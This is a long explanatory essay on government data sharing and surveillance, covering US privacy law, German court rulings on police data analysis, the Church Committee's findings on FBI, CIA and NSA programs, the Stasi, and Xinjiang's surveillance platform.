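Suppose a benefits agency wants to send its client list to an investigative agency every month. Under the Privacy Act, it must publish a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, naming the files, the recipient and the purpose, and allow 30 days for comments before it begins. The agency itself decides whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one, and needs no approval from a judge. Someone who objects can sue later, but to win damages they must prove that the agency broke the law intentionally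 or willfully and caused actual harm. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that this harm must be financial, so mental distress does not count. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents.

Agencies found the exception useful almost at once. In 1977 the Department of Health, Education and Welfare compared welfare rolls with the federal payroll to find government employees who were drawing benefits. A lawyer at the Civil Service Commission, which held the payroll data, objected that it had not been collected to detect welfare fraud. The match went ahead, and similar ones followed.

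Congress responded with the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which regulates matching without forbidding it. Agencies that want to compare their files to check benefit claims or recover overpayments must first sign a written agreement stating the purpose, the legal authority and the expected savings. A *data integrity board* of the agency's own senior officials must then approve it. Before stopping someone's benefit because of a match, the agency must generally check the information independently, notify the person and allow time for a reply. These steps protect people against false matches but do little for those who object to accurate ones. The Act also exempts many matches for tax and law-enforcement purposes.

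### The German census judgment

West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned from the individual's position rather than the agency's. The government had planned a census for April 1983, and a large protest movement called for a boycott. The court suspended the census two weeks before it was due and gave its full judgment that December.

The judges reasoned that a computer can store facts about a person indefinitely, retrieve them in seconds and combine them with other collections into a nearly complete profile, which the person cannot check. No item of personal data is therefore trivial in itself, because its importance depends on what it can be combined with. The court also considered how people behave when they do not know what others know about them. Someone who expects the authorities to record attendance at a meeting may stay away, which the court saw as a loss to democracy as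 well as to the individual.

The court derived from these premises a right to *informational self-determination*, which lets each person decide, in principle, whether their data is disclosed and how it is used. The state can restrict this right only through a clear statute that serves an important public interest and goes no further than necessary. The statute must also specify what the data will be used for, and an agency needs a further legal basis to use it for anything else. Unlike the American third-party doctrine, the German ruling protects data even after a person has handed it over.

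The court upheld most of the census, including its questions, but struck down a provision that let local authorities use the answers to correct their registers of residents. On this reasoning, a census may ask so much only because its answers are kept from officials who make decisions about individuals. The government rewrote the law and held the census in 1987.

### Police software as a separate intrusion

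Forty years later the court had to decide what this right meant for data the police already held lawfully. In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Gotham, a data-analysis program from the American company Palantir, and named its version hessenDATA. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Automated data analysis* (2023) describes a platform that continually drew in data from three police databases, including the case-management system for all proceedings. It also used telephone records, data from seized phones and messages between police stations. About 2,100 people had access, and the police used the platform in about 14,000 cases a year. Hamburg passed a law similar to Hesse's but never applied it.

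Hesse had a serious argument for joining the files. For years, German police had failed to connect a series of murders committed across the country by the NSU, a neo-Nazi group, and Hesse's lawmakers blamed such failures partly on databases that were not linked. The court accepted that finding hidden links is a legitimate aim and that no less intrusive method would work equally well.

But the court held that analysing stored data by computer is a separate intrusion from collecting it and needs its own justification. It explained that the rule tying data to its original purpose dates from a time when people did the linking, so what the police could learn depended on "the practical limits on the amount of work that could be done". Software is designed to remove those limits. It can produce a profile of someone's movements or relationships that no officer could have assembled by hand, and can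 cast suspicion on people who have done nothing to attract it. The ruling in effect gives practical obscurity constitutional protection within a government's own files.

The police need stronger grounds for more powerful analysis. A law that lets them search nearly all their data by any method must require an identifiable danger to an especially important interest, such as a person's life. If the legislature excludes sensitive data, makes officers add files by hand or permits only simple matching, the police can act on weaker grounds. Self-learning systems need special safeguards, because even their users may be unable to trace how the systems reached a result. The provisions before the court, on preventing future crimes, fell far short of this standard. Hesse's provision accounted for 12,000 of the state's 14,000 annual cases. The court struck down Hamburg's provision, but let Hesse keep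 using its own under strict temporary conditions until the end of September 2023.

### What German legislatures did next

The ruling led to more police data analysis and more laws governing it. On the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister announced that he would prepare a legal basis for his state's own system (*Herrmann*, Euro Security, 2023). Bäuerle's *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (2026) describes a wave of similar state and federal laws. He notes that the court had already reviewed security agencies' information powers in nearly three dozen decisions, and that here too it asked for improvements without rejecting the tool altogether. In Baden-Württemberg, a parliamentary committee backed a data-analysis law in October 2025.

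Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislatures have made so little use of the limits the court offered, especially the option to restrict which files are included. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, objects to how the data is pooled, before anyone runs a search. Police forces merge the data of suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders in one permanent pool, and Botta considers the laws unconstitutional because they set neither a threshold for including someone nor a date for deletion. A witness who once gave a statement about a burglary can then turn up in a search for something else. When the files were separate, an officer would have needed a reason to open the burglary file.

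Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026) argue in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates* that friction between government offices wastes time but also acts as a control, and that efficient software can remove the control along with the delay. An officer who needs a file from another department must explain the request to someone, who may refuse it. A search on a shared platform can leave a log entry, but the log works as a control only if someone reads it.

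Constitutional complaints against the new laws of Hesse and Bavaria are pending. In the Hesse case, the Chaos Computer Club sent the court a statement on whether outsiders can audit such software (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx 2026). The federal government wants the same powers for its own police forces. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, objects that its bills would do nothing to stop officers from searching all the available data for a single piece of information. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, first debated a package of digital police powers in July 2026, and on 20 October Deutscher Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described the data-analysis powers as planned. Germany's intelligence services have been expanding their automated analysis for more than a decade, according to the think tank interface, and no statute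 yet sets specific rules for it.

### The American order against silos

The United States had no comparable constitutional ruling when it moved towards joining its files. On 20 March 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order to eliminate "information silos". It told agencies to give officials he designated full access to unclassified records, to share data with one another as far as the law allowed, and to obtain data from state programs that receive federal money. The stated aim was to find waste and fraud, which are harder to detect when files are separate. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so what happened to each set of records depended largely on which law protected it.

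The Privacy Act was a weak barrier. The Social Security Administration opened its files to the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team that Trump set up in January 2025. A federal judge in Maryland blocked most of this access, finding that the team had not shown why it needed the records of nearly everyone in the country. In June 2025 the Supreme Court lifted the block while the case continued. In January 2026 the Justice Department admitted in court that team members had shared data through an outside server that the Social Security Administration had not approved.

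More specific laws held up better. The statute behind the federal food aid program limits who may see recipients' personal details and for what purpose. The Department of Agriculture cited the order and demanded that states hand over those details, but in October 2025 a federal judge in California stopped it from enforcing the demand against the states that had sued.

Since 1976, a separate law has forbidden the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to disclose tax records except under listed conditions. One exception covers criminal investigations unrelated to tax. In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security signed an agreement to use that exception for immigration enforcement, and the acting head of the IRS resigned. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) then asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000.

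The court rulings on this agreement conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because they addressed different questions. A federal judge in Washington refused to block the agreement in May 2025, and an appeals court upheld that refusal in February 2026, reading the statute to allow the IRS to share addresses for criminal investigations. Another judge examined what the IRS had done. The law requires the requesting agency to supply the taxpayer's name and address, so that the IRS confirms the identity of someone already under investigation. ICE had sent many entries without a usable address, and the IRS had answered them anyway. The judge suspended the sharing policy in November 2025, after ICE had received the addresses, and later found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,700 times. The ruling also could not restore a practical benefit of tax confidentiality, since people without legal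 status are less likely to file returns if they expect the IRS to tell ICE where they live.

The expanded citizenship check is the clearest example of what joining files can do. Benefit offices first used the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements program (SAVE) to look up immigrants' status, usually one person at a time and with an immigration number. In 2025 Homeland Security linked SAVE to Social Security records, made it free for states and let officials upload whole voter lists. SAVE could now check people born in the United States, who have no immigration file. The department published the Privacy Act notice for the new system at the end of October, months after the searches had begun. In November a federal judge doubted that the expansion was lawful but declined to suspend it, because the challengers had not shown that it would cause them irreparable harm while the case continued.

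Texas ran its list of more than 18 million voters through SAVE and announced 2,724 possible noncitizens. On that scale, even a search that wrongly flagged only one citizen in 10,000 would flag about 1,800 citizens, or two-thirds of the Texas total. In Travis County, officials found that about a quarter of the flagged voters had already given the state proof of citizenship. Social Security's citizenship records are prone to being outdated, because the agency often records citizenship when it issues a number and may not learn that the holder later naturalized. An outdated entry did little harm while the agency used it mainly to pay pensions, but once the files were joined, a voter could have to prove their citizenship again or lose their registration because of it.

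## Secret files on Americans and the Church Committee, 1945 to 1978

People can object to what the government does with their records only if they know the records exist. For nearly thirty years after the Second World War, American intelligence agencies copied telegrams, opened letters and kept files on political activists without telling the public or, sometimes, the President. Most of the evidence comes from the Church Committee, a Senate committee led by Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, that investigated the agencies in 1975 and 1976. According to the committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), FBI headquarters alone had more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files, 65,000 of them opened in 1972.

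### Telegrams on paper and on magnetic tape

During World War II, military censors could read every international telegram. In August 1945 the Army sent two representatives to New York to persuade the cable companies to keep supplying foreign governments' messages. An official at ITT refused. Western Union agreed to take part unless the Attorney General ruled the arrangement illegal. The representatives then returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company holding out. ITT and RCA both joined, although the companies' lawyers had advised against it.

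According to the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, the companies remained nervous. In 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured them that they would not face prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. In 1948 his department asked Congress to relax section 605, the law against divulging communications, but dropped the request to avoid an open debate in the Senate. The companies sought assurances again in 1949 and apparently never again after that. They never asked whether the government was reading their American customers' telegrams.

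The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, inherited the operation, codenamed SHAMROCK, when President Truman created the agency in 1952. RCA and ITT handed over nearly all their international traffic, while Western Union supplied only certain foreign messages. At first, government employees sorted much of this material by hand. A former NSA official remembered "literally miles and miles and miles of punched tape", and several witnesses thought there was far too much for anyone to select messages by content.

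That changed when RCA began storing its traffic on magnetic tape in 1963. By 1964 an NSA computer could search the tapes for particular names, so it could pick out an American's telegram that a person sorting by hand would probably have passed over. Analysts then read the telegrams the computer selected, which made their time go much further. In SHAMROCK's last two or three years, they reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month, which would be full-time work for about eight people at 30 seconds per telegram.

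The names came from *watch lists*, which the NSA had used since the early 1960s, at first mainly to monitor travel to Cuba and protect the President. The lists grew after October 1967, when the Army asked the NSA to look for foreign influence on antiwar and "Black Power" groups. The NSA formalized the program in 1969 under the codename MINARET. Between 1967 and 1973, about 1,200 Americans were on the lists, some 950 of them at the FBI's request. The NSA sent other agencies about 2,000 reports as a result. Most of the intercepted messages were personal and harmless, and the Church Committee found no evidence in them of significant foreign support for the protesters. The NSA left its own name off the reports and asked some recipients to destroy or return them within two weeks, precautions it did not take even with its most sensitive foreign intelligence.

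The NSA also kept files on about 75,000 Americans, often because an intercepted message had mentioned their names. For at least 13 years, one or more CIA employees worked full time in these files without NSA supervision. The NSA destroyed the files in 1974, after officials decided they were not worth the time, money and storage space.

### Letters to and from the Soviet Union

The CIA's largest letter-opening project ran in New York from 1953 to 1973. Postal officials let CIA officers examine the outside of mail to and from the Soviet Union, on the understanding that the officers would not open it. The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) includes the CIA's totals for the project.

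| What the CIA did | Letters | Share of those available |
|---|---|---|
| Had access to the letter | 28,322,796 | 100% |
| Photographed the envelope | 2,705,706 | 9.6% |
| Opened the letter and copied it | 215,820 | 0.8% |

About four security officers screened the mail and opened it with a kettle and a narrow stick. Each letter took five to fifteen seconds to open, so opening all the letters over twenty years took at most 900 hours, less than half a year of one person's work. Reading them took much longer. At headquarters, two to six analysts translated or summarized the letters, and the CIA indexed the copies. The shortage of analysts probably protected more correspondents than the difficulty of opening envelopes did.

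The CIA officers who opened mail chose most of the letters more or less at random. Only about a quarter of the openings came from a watch list, which grew to about 600 names. One officer recalled following his "individual taste", which favored Latin American letters that the Post Office had misrouted. The CIA's inspector general suggested that the officers should learn what headquarters wanted, but their superiors preferred random selection. In 1971 the officers opened a letter from Senator Church. The CIA responded by creating a separate file for politicians' mail, but it did not tell its officers to stop opening such letters.

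Howard Osborn, a former CIA director of security, told the Church Committee that he had known the mail-opening project was illegal the whole time he held the post. Internal reviews in 1960 and 1969 were unfavourable, but the CIA continued the project after both. In 1970 the CIA's director signed a document for President Nixon falsely stating that the agencies had stopped opening mail. A former CIA employee at the Postal Service could have ended the project but kept quiet for several years, partly because of a secrecy agreement. The CIA stopped in February 1973, when it judged the political risk of exposure too great.

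### CHAOS and its backlog

In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson wanted to know whether foreigners were behind the protests in American cities and universities. The CIA set up a group to find out, and this became Operation CHAOS. The Rockefeller Commission's *Special Operations Group*, part of a presidential inquiry, puts the operation's eventual staff at 52. Most of the officers were analysts who read reports, many from the FBI, and extracted every name for a computer index. The index grew to about 300,000 people and organizations, and 7,200 American citizens had files of their own.

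The computer could find every document that mentioned a name, but it could not identify which ones mattered. In 1969 the CIA's director, Richard Helms, said the operation's main problem was a backlog of undigested information. When the commission sampled the files, it found mostly unanalysed FBI reports and newspaper clippings. The CIA kept a file on the publisher Grove Press, apparently because Grove had published a book by the Soviet spy Kim Philby. Grove had also released a sex film, so CIA analysts collected reviews of it.

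The CIA repeatedly reported that it had found no significant foreign connection with the unrest. The White House took this as a sign that the agency had not looked hard enough and asked it to fill the gaps, so CHAOS received more staff and its own agents. A search like this can go on indefinitely if those who ordered it do not accept a negative result.

### COINTELPRO

From 1956 to 1971 the FBI went beyond watching political groups and ran secret programs to disrupt them, called COINTELPRO (short for "counterintelligence program"). According to the Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), headquarters approved 2,370 separate actions, more than half of them against the Communist Party. The other targets were the Socialist Workers Party, white supremacist groups such as the Ku Klux Klan, black organizations and the student "New Left". Agents wrote anonymous letters accusing activists of adultery,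 tried to get people fired, and spread false rumours that members of violent groups were police informers. They mailed Martin Luther King Jr. a recording from microphones hidden in his hotel rooms, with a note that he understood as a threat to release it unless he killed himself.

The bureau's informants and other surveillance supplied the personal details that made these attacks possible. In a sample of domestic intelligence cases, 83 percent involved informants and only 5 percent involved electronic surveillance. The FBI budgeted more than $7 million for its domestic security informants in 1976, over twice what it spent on informants against organized crime.

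The FBI's investigations produced few results. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that 1.3 percent of 17,528 FBI investigations of individuals in 1974 led to a conviction, and that about 2 percent gave advance knowledge of any activity, legal or illegal. The FBI objected that the figures left out investigations of groups. The Church Committee accepted that informants had sometimes prevented violence, including a plan to ambush police officers, but found little to justify investigating people for their opinions.

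### How the secrets came out

Christopher Pyle, a former Army captain who had taught at the Army's intelligence school, made the first major disclosure. In January 1970 he reported in the *Washington Monthly* that about 1,000 plainclothes Army agents were watching civilian political activity. The Church Committee later estimated that the Army had kept files on 100,000 Americans. It also found that Army agents had attended a Halloween party for schoolchildren because they suspected that a local dissident might be there.

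Senator Sam Ervin held hearings, and the Army cut back the program and ordered its files destroyed. People the Army had watched also sued, but in 1972 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that being discouraged from speaking out was not enough, by itself, to let them challenge the surveillance. Justice William Rehnquist, who voted with the majority, had defended the program before Ervin's subcommittee as a Justice Department official.

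On the night of 8 March 1971, eight people broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania. They took more than 1,000 documents and mailed copies to journalists and members of Congress. One memo recommended more interviews with New Left activists to make them believe "there is an FBI agent behind every mailbox". Another document carried the unexplained word "COINTELPRO". The FBI never caught the burglars, but it ended the COINTELPRO programs seven weeks after the break-in "for security reasons". In December 1973, the television reporter Carl Stern obtained the first documents explaining the word, after suing under the Freedom of Information Act.

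On 22 December 1974, Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had kept files on at least 10,000 Americans. The article led to the Rockefeller Commission and to investigations by both houses of Congress, according to *CI in the Turbulent 1960s and 1970s*. Nearly five years had passed since Pyle's article, and Watergate had forced Nixon from office. Each disclosure had exposed one agency, and Congress did not decide to examine them all together until after Hersh's article.

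### What the committee could and could not find

The Senate created the Church Committee in January 1975, with eleven members, a large professional staff and the power to compel testimony. Its mandate, quoted in the committee's *Intelligence Activities*, was to investigate "illegal, improper, or unethical activities" by the agencies and decide whether the NSA needed a law of its own. The committee interviewed about 800 people and compared what officials said with their files. Snider recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that he was 30 and had no background in foreign intelligence when he was assigned to investigate the NSA, after working on Ervin's Army inquiry.

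The investigation of SHAMROCK was slow even with these powers. In June 1975 the committee's staff asked the NSA about a hint they had found in the Rockefeller Commission's papers, and the agency did not confirm it. In July it offered to brief only Church and the committee's senior Republican. Newspapers printed parts of the story that summer, and in September the NSA gave the committee its first detailed account. Church read a report on SHAMROCK into the public record in November, over the agency's objections. In March 1976, shortly before the final report went to press, the NSA announced that a junior employee had held a file on the operation all along.

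The committee also could not establish whether COINTELPRO had ended. The 1971 order had allowed agents to propose similar actions in individual cases, and they would have filed those proposals among the bureau's 500,000 case files. Finding them all would have required searching every file, and this practical obscurity protected the FBI from Senate scrutiny. The committee and the FBI together found three later instances.

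The Church Committee concluded that every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Nixon's had used the agencies to gather political information, and that the programs tended to spread beyond their original targets. It blamed the agencies, but also Congress and successive Attorneys General, who had rarely asked questions. It recommended limiting the FBI to investigating what people did rather than what they believed, while preserving its work against spies and terrorists. It also said exposure alone would not prevent a repetition.

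### Four reforms

The Supreme Court had already imposed one important restraint in 1972, in a case usually called *Keith* after the trial judge, Damon Keith. The Attorney General had approved a wiretap without a warrant, and it had recorded a man accused of bombing a CIA office in Michigan. The Court held unanimously that the government needed a warrant to tap domestic groups, even for national security. It did not decide what rule applied to foreign powers and their agents.

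Prosecutors therefore had to find out whether agencies had overheard a defendant unlawfully. Through these inquiries, a Justice Department official learned in 1973 of the NSA's watch lists, "of which we had no previous knowledge", as the official wrote in a memorandum that the Church Committee cites. The government dropped one prosecution, the Attorney General questioned whether the lists were legal, and the NSA stopped using them against Americans. MINARET ended before Hersh's article appeared because defendants in criminal trials had a right to ask about such surveillance. SHAMROCK, which produced no known evidence for a trial, continued until the Defense Secretary closed it in May 1975.

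The second reform was a set of guidelines that Attorney General Edward Levi issued in 1976. They allowed the FBI to open a full domestic security investigation only if specific facts suggested that a person or group was, or might be, involved in violence that broke federal law. The number of these investigations fell from more than 20,000 in 1973 to a few hundred by late 1976. Most of the drop came before the guidelines took effect, which suggests that fear of the inquiries caused much of it. Congress never turned the guidelines into a statute, and later Attorneys General loosened them in 1983, 2002 and 2008.

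The third was permanent oversight. The Senate set up a standing intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977. Because these committees help set the agencies' budgets, officials have a strong reason to answer their questions. But the committees meet mostly in private, so outsiders find it hard to judge how closely they examine the agencies.

Congress answered the question that *Keith* had left open by passing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which requires a judge's order for most wiretaps inside the United States aimed at foreign powers or their agents. A special court that meets in secret issues these orders. Its members are ordinary federal judges chosen by the Chief Justice, seven at first and now eleven.

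### An application to the secret court

The best-documented application to this court concerned Carter Page, an American who had advised Donald Trump's presidential campaign. In October 2016 an FBI agent swore to a statement of facts meant to show that Page was an agent of Russia. Because Page was a citizen, the government had to connect him with secret intelligence work that might involve a crime. This requirement is weaker than the Wiretap Act's, which is probable cause that a listed crime is involved. The government also could not rely solely on activities that the First Amendment protects, such as political speech.

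Justice Department lawyers drafted an application from the facts and sent it to the court's legal staff, who replied with questions. The FBI's director certified that the bureau was seeking foreign intelligence and could not reasonably get it by ordinary methods. The Deputy Attorney General then approved the application, which had to include minimization rules for anything irrelevant that the tap might pick up. One judge read it, found probable cause and authorized surveillance for 90 days. Nobody argued on Page's behalf. Three other judges each renewed the order once, and Page learned of the surveillance from the press.

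In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications. The FBI had not told the judges, for example, that Page had an approved relationship with another American agency and had given it information about his Russian contacts. The department later conceded that it had lacked sufficient grounds for the last two orders. It never charged Page with a crime. Several senior officials had to sign the applications and four judges approved them, but they all relied on what the FBI chose to include. Unlike defendants in ordinary wiretap cases, targets of the secret court seldom get a chance to challenge the application. The government must notify them only if it plans to use the evidence in a legal proceeding, and even then courts usually don't let them see the application.

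From 1979 to 2012 the court's judges approved roughly 33,900 applications and refused about a dozen, a lower refusal rate than the wiretap courts' one in about 1,700. These figures don't show how many applications the government changed or withdrew after the court's staff raised objections. The presiding judge told the Senate in 2013 that nearly a quarter of applications over three months had changed in substance during review. By a fuller count, the court in 2017 refused 26 of 1,614 applications outright, refused 50 in part and modified 391. The court's review therefore changes many applications, although its judges still refuse very few outright.

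### Less surveillance, or better rules for it?

Critics argue that the reforms regulated surveillance more than they reduced it. The court approved about 200 applications in 1979 and nearly 2,400 in 2007. The 1978 Act also did not cover much of the NSA's interception of international communications, as long as the agency did not target a particular American in the United States. The Church Committee had compared this collection to a vacuum cleaner, because the NSA took in everything on a link and then searched it for words of interest. After 1973 the agency stopped searching for Americans by name, but its analysts still read Americans' messages that matched other terms. In 2008 Congress amended the Act to allow much more collection of this kind from companies inside the country.

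The criticism is weaker for political surveillance at home. The CIA stopped opening letters in New York, the Army withdrew its agents from protest meetings, and the FBI closed thousands of investigations. These programs had few defenders once they became public, partly because they had produced little. The reforms changed less where the agencies could cite a foreign target.

Others complained that the reforms went too far. In December 1975 gunmen killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, and the agency's supporters blamed the atmosphere the inquiries had created. The committee had not named Welch, and a magazine had already published his identity. A more serious charge is that the reforms hampered investigators before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 1978 Act required foreign intelligence to be "the purpose" of a tap, and officials came to believe that they had to keep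 intelligence investigators apart from prosecutors. In August 2001 FBI agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student with links to al-Qaeda, and wanted to search his laptop. FBI headquarters thought there was too little evidence tying him to a foreign power and did not apply to the court. A search might have led investigators to others in the plot. In 2002 the court's own appeals panel ruled that the Act had never required the separation from prosecutors. Because the court worked in secret and heard only the government, it had taken 24 years for an appeal to correct the officials' stricter reading of the Act.

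## Surveillance in East Germany and China, 1950 to 2026

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, protected communist party rule from 1950 until the winter of 1989-90. The country's constitution guaranteed civil rights, but the Stasi opened mail and tapped telephones anyway, and nobody could take it to court, according to Jedlitschka's *The Lives of Others* (2012). East Germany had no equivalent of the Church Committee either, so the Stasi was limited mainly by how many people it could put to work.

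In 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informants in a population of 16.4 million, or one employee or informant for every 59 inhabitants. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports that historians had put the number of informants at 174,000 until a new count in 2008. The Stasi had one full-time employee for every 180 people, while the Soviet KGB had one for every 595. At the East German ratio, the United States would have about 1.9 million full-time secret police today.

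Stasi informants kept their ordinary jobs and reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends. The Stasi chose them, usually turning volunteers away, and each one met an officer regularly in secret. The Stasi's coverage of an area therefore depended on how many informants the local officers recruited and managed. In some counties about one resident in 100 was an active informant, and in others about one in 800. The district of Karl-Marx-Stadt had 11 percent of East Germany's population but a third of the people under constant watch.

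### Card indexes and missed warnings

An officer who wanted to know whether the Stasi had anything on a person asked its central card department. Clerks there looked up the name in an index called F 16. According to the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archives, F 16 holds more than five million cards and registers about a million West Germans. The person's card gave a registration number, which led to a card in a second index, F 22. That card showed the type of case and the officer responsible, but not the person's real name. A clerk needed both indexes to connect a person with a case, which kept the Stasi's secrets from its own staff.

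The Stasi's filing system worked well for an officer who already had a name. Finding everyone who had complained about the last election would have meant reading the files, which eventually filled 111 kilometres of shelves. Individual departments also kept their own indexes. The Stasi Records Archive counts about 5,700 of these indexes, with some 41 million cards in all.

The Stasi twice failed to foresee a national uprising. Strikes and demonstrations across the country surprised it in June 1953, three years after its founding, and it expanded substantially afterwards. In June 1989 it reported to the party leadership that the opposition consisted of about 160 groups with some 2,500 active members. At the end of August its minister, Erich Mielke, asked his district commanders whether another 1953 was about to break out, and one assured him that it was not. Within weeks, hundreds of thousands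 of people were demonstrating. Most of them had not openly opposed the government before, so they cannot have been on any list of known opponents. The Stasi had also reported widespread anger about shortages and travel restrictions, but the party leaders did little about either.

### The lasting cost of informants

The Stasi's informants seem to have damaged East German society for decades. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) tried to measure that damage by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. Comparing counties across the whole country could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more heavily where people already distrusted the government. East German districts made no laws of their own, but each district's Stasi office decided how to watch its territory. To isolate the effect of those decisions,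 the study predicted the number of informants in each county from the average in the rest of its district. It then used a household survey to follow people according to where they had lived in 1989.

The study reports the effect of about one extra informant for every 700 residents, a typical difference between counties. In surveys between 1990 and 2010, after the informants had stopped reporting, people from the more heavily watched county trusted strangers a tenth of a standard deviation less and were 4.5 percentage points less likely to say they would vote. They earned 84 euros a month less, and the share of time they spent unemployed was 1.4 percentage points higher.

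The study's design is careful, but it relies on small differences in the share of informants. Neighbouring counties in different districts differed by 0.149 percentage points, only slightly more than the 0.121 points between neighbours in the same district. The study found no sign that the more heavily watched counties already had lower turnout or higher unemployment before the war, but with only 102 observations it could easily have missed a modest difference. The estimates also cover the effects of everything the Stasi did in a county, including arrests and ruined careers, so they cannot show how much of the harm came from informing alone.

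### How the Stasi ended

The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November 1989. Stasi officers had begun to shred and burn their files, and people noticed the smoke. Civil-rights activists occupied the Stasi's offices in Erfurt on 4 December, and protesters elsewhere did the same. On 15 January 1990 a crowd stormed the headquarters in Berlin, and that month the government dissolved the organization. The occupiers saved most of the archive, along with about 15,500 bags of torn paper, but the foreign espionage department had destroyed many of its records.

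A law that took effect on 29 December 1991 let people read the files the Stasi had kept on them. Archivists black out other people's private details, but victims can learn the real names of those who informed on them. More than three million people have viewed their files, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Exorcizing the Stasi* (1991). Public employers could also use the archive to screen out former informants.

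The Stasi ended through political collapse rather than through a check. A check stops a particular practice while leaving the government in place, so people can use the check again when the next abuse comes to light. East Germans could stop the Stasi only by bringing down the state it served. That took forty years, and the Stasi grew in almost every one of them. The records law came too late to limit the Stasi's surveillance, although it may deter future informants who fear that a later parliament will open the files.

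### The platform in Xinjiang

China's Communist Party long relied on similar methods, tracking people through their employers, residence permits and secret personal files. These worked as long as people stayed in one place, but mass migration after 1979 weakened all three. Around 2000 the police began connecting their separate databases. The German constitutional court treats such linking as an intrusion that needs its own legal basis, but Chinese police answer only to the Party.

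The Chinese authorities have taken surveillance furthest in Xinjiang, a western region with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Police there use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in May 2019. The organization obtained a copy of the mobile app officials use to communicate with the platform, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it. The researchers could not see the central system without a password, but the app's code showed what information officials had to collect and whom they had to investigate.

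The platform collects data from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity meters and officials, and links it to each person's identity number. If a household uses an unusual amount of electricity, the platform sends an official the meter reading and the dates. The official visits, chooses an explanation from a menu, such as renovation, new appliances or "no explanation", and decides whether the police should investigate further. The platform also flags people who buy petrol for a car registered to someone else, stop using their phones, or stay abroad "too long". A relative's new phone number can also prompt an investigation. The app lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

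Someone on the platform's lists may set off an alarm at a checkpoint. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved freely for a week after the police released him, until an alarm sounded as he entered a shopping mall. Officers told him to avoid public places because "they update the list every day".

Most of this requires little artificial intelligence. Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the platform seemed to follow simple rules, such as ordering an investigation whenever a driver is not the car's registered owner. People made the harder judgments. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and question families, or one for every 65 Turkic Muslims. That is close to the Stasi's ratio, although the officials did not all serve at once and the figure leaves out the police. One official said that colleagues had worked until their eyes were red. The platform made collecting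 and sorting information much less work, but it generated so many alerts that the authorities still needed an enormous workforce to follow them up.

### Two leaks

The app did not show how many people the platform caught, but leaked documents gave some figures. In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the China Cables, a set of secret directives and bulletins. According to one bulletin, the platform identified 24,412 suspicious people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps and put 706 in criminal detention. They can hardly have investigated so many cases carefully in a week.

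The Xinjiang Police Files, which the researcher Adrian Zenz and a group of news organizations published in May 2022, came from hacked police computers. They included photographs of more than 2,800 detainees. The BBC used the files to calculate that almost 23,000 people in one county, more than 12 percent of its adults, had been in a camp or prison in 2017 and 2018. In more than a hundred entries in the files, police had treated an out-of-credit phone as a sign that its owner was avoiding surveillance.

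Foreign governments responded, though partly to earlier evidence. The United States had already restricted exports to several Chinese surveillance companies in October 2019. In July 2020 it imposed sanctions on Xinjiang's party secretary, Chen Quanguo, and on Zhu Hailun, who had signed the leaked instructions for running the camps. A US law passed in December 2021 bars imports from Xinjiang unless the importer can show that no forced labour was involved. In August 2022 the UN human rights office found that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. But the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 in October against debating the report.

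The leaks' immediate effect inside China was more secrecy. The Associated Press reported in December 2019 that Xinjiang officials were deleting data and destroying documents in response. That month the regional government announced that everyone in the camps had "graduated". Some camps did close, but many detainees had already received long prison sentences. American leaks in the 1970s led to hearings, lawsuits and new laws, but China had no independent court or legislature that could take up the evidence.

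### Facial recognition and protest

It is hard to establish whether such technology prevents protest, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. When unrest in a prefecture (an area roughly the size of a large county or small province) rose by one standard deviation, police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition technology in the next quarter.

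To test whether the purchases reduced unrest, the study used the weather, which affects whether people gather but does not depend on what the police have bought. It identified the weather conditions that tended to coincide with unrest when there was also unrest elsewhere in China, and found that they had less effect in places that already owned more of the technology. One standard deviation more facial recognition reduced the effect of these conditions by about a quarter. Combined with additional surveillance cameras, it reduced the effect by more than half, while cameras on their own made no clear difference. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run local governments.

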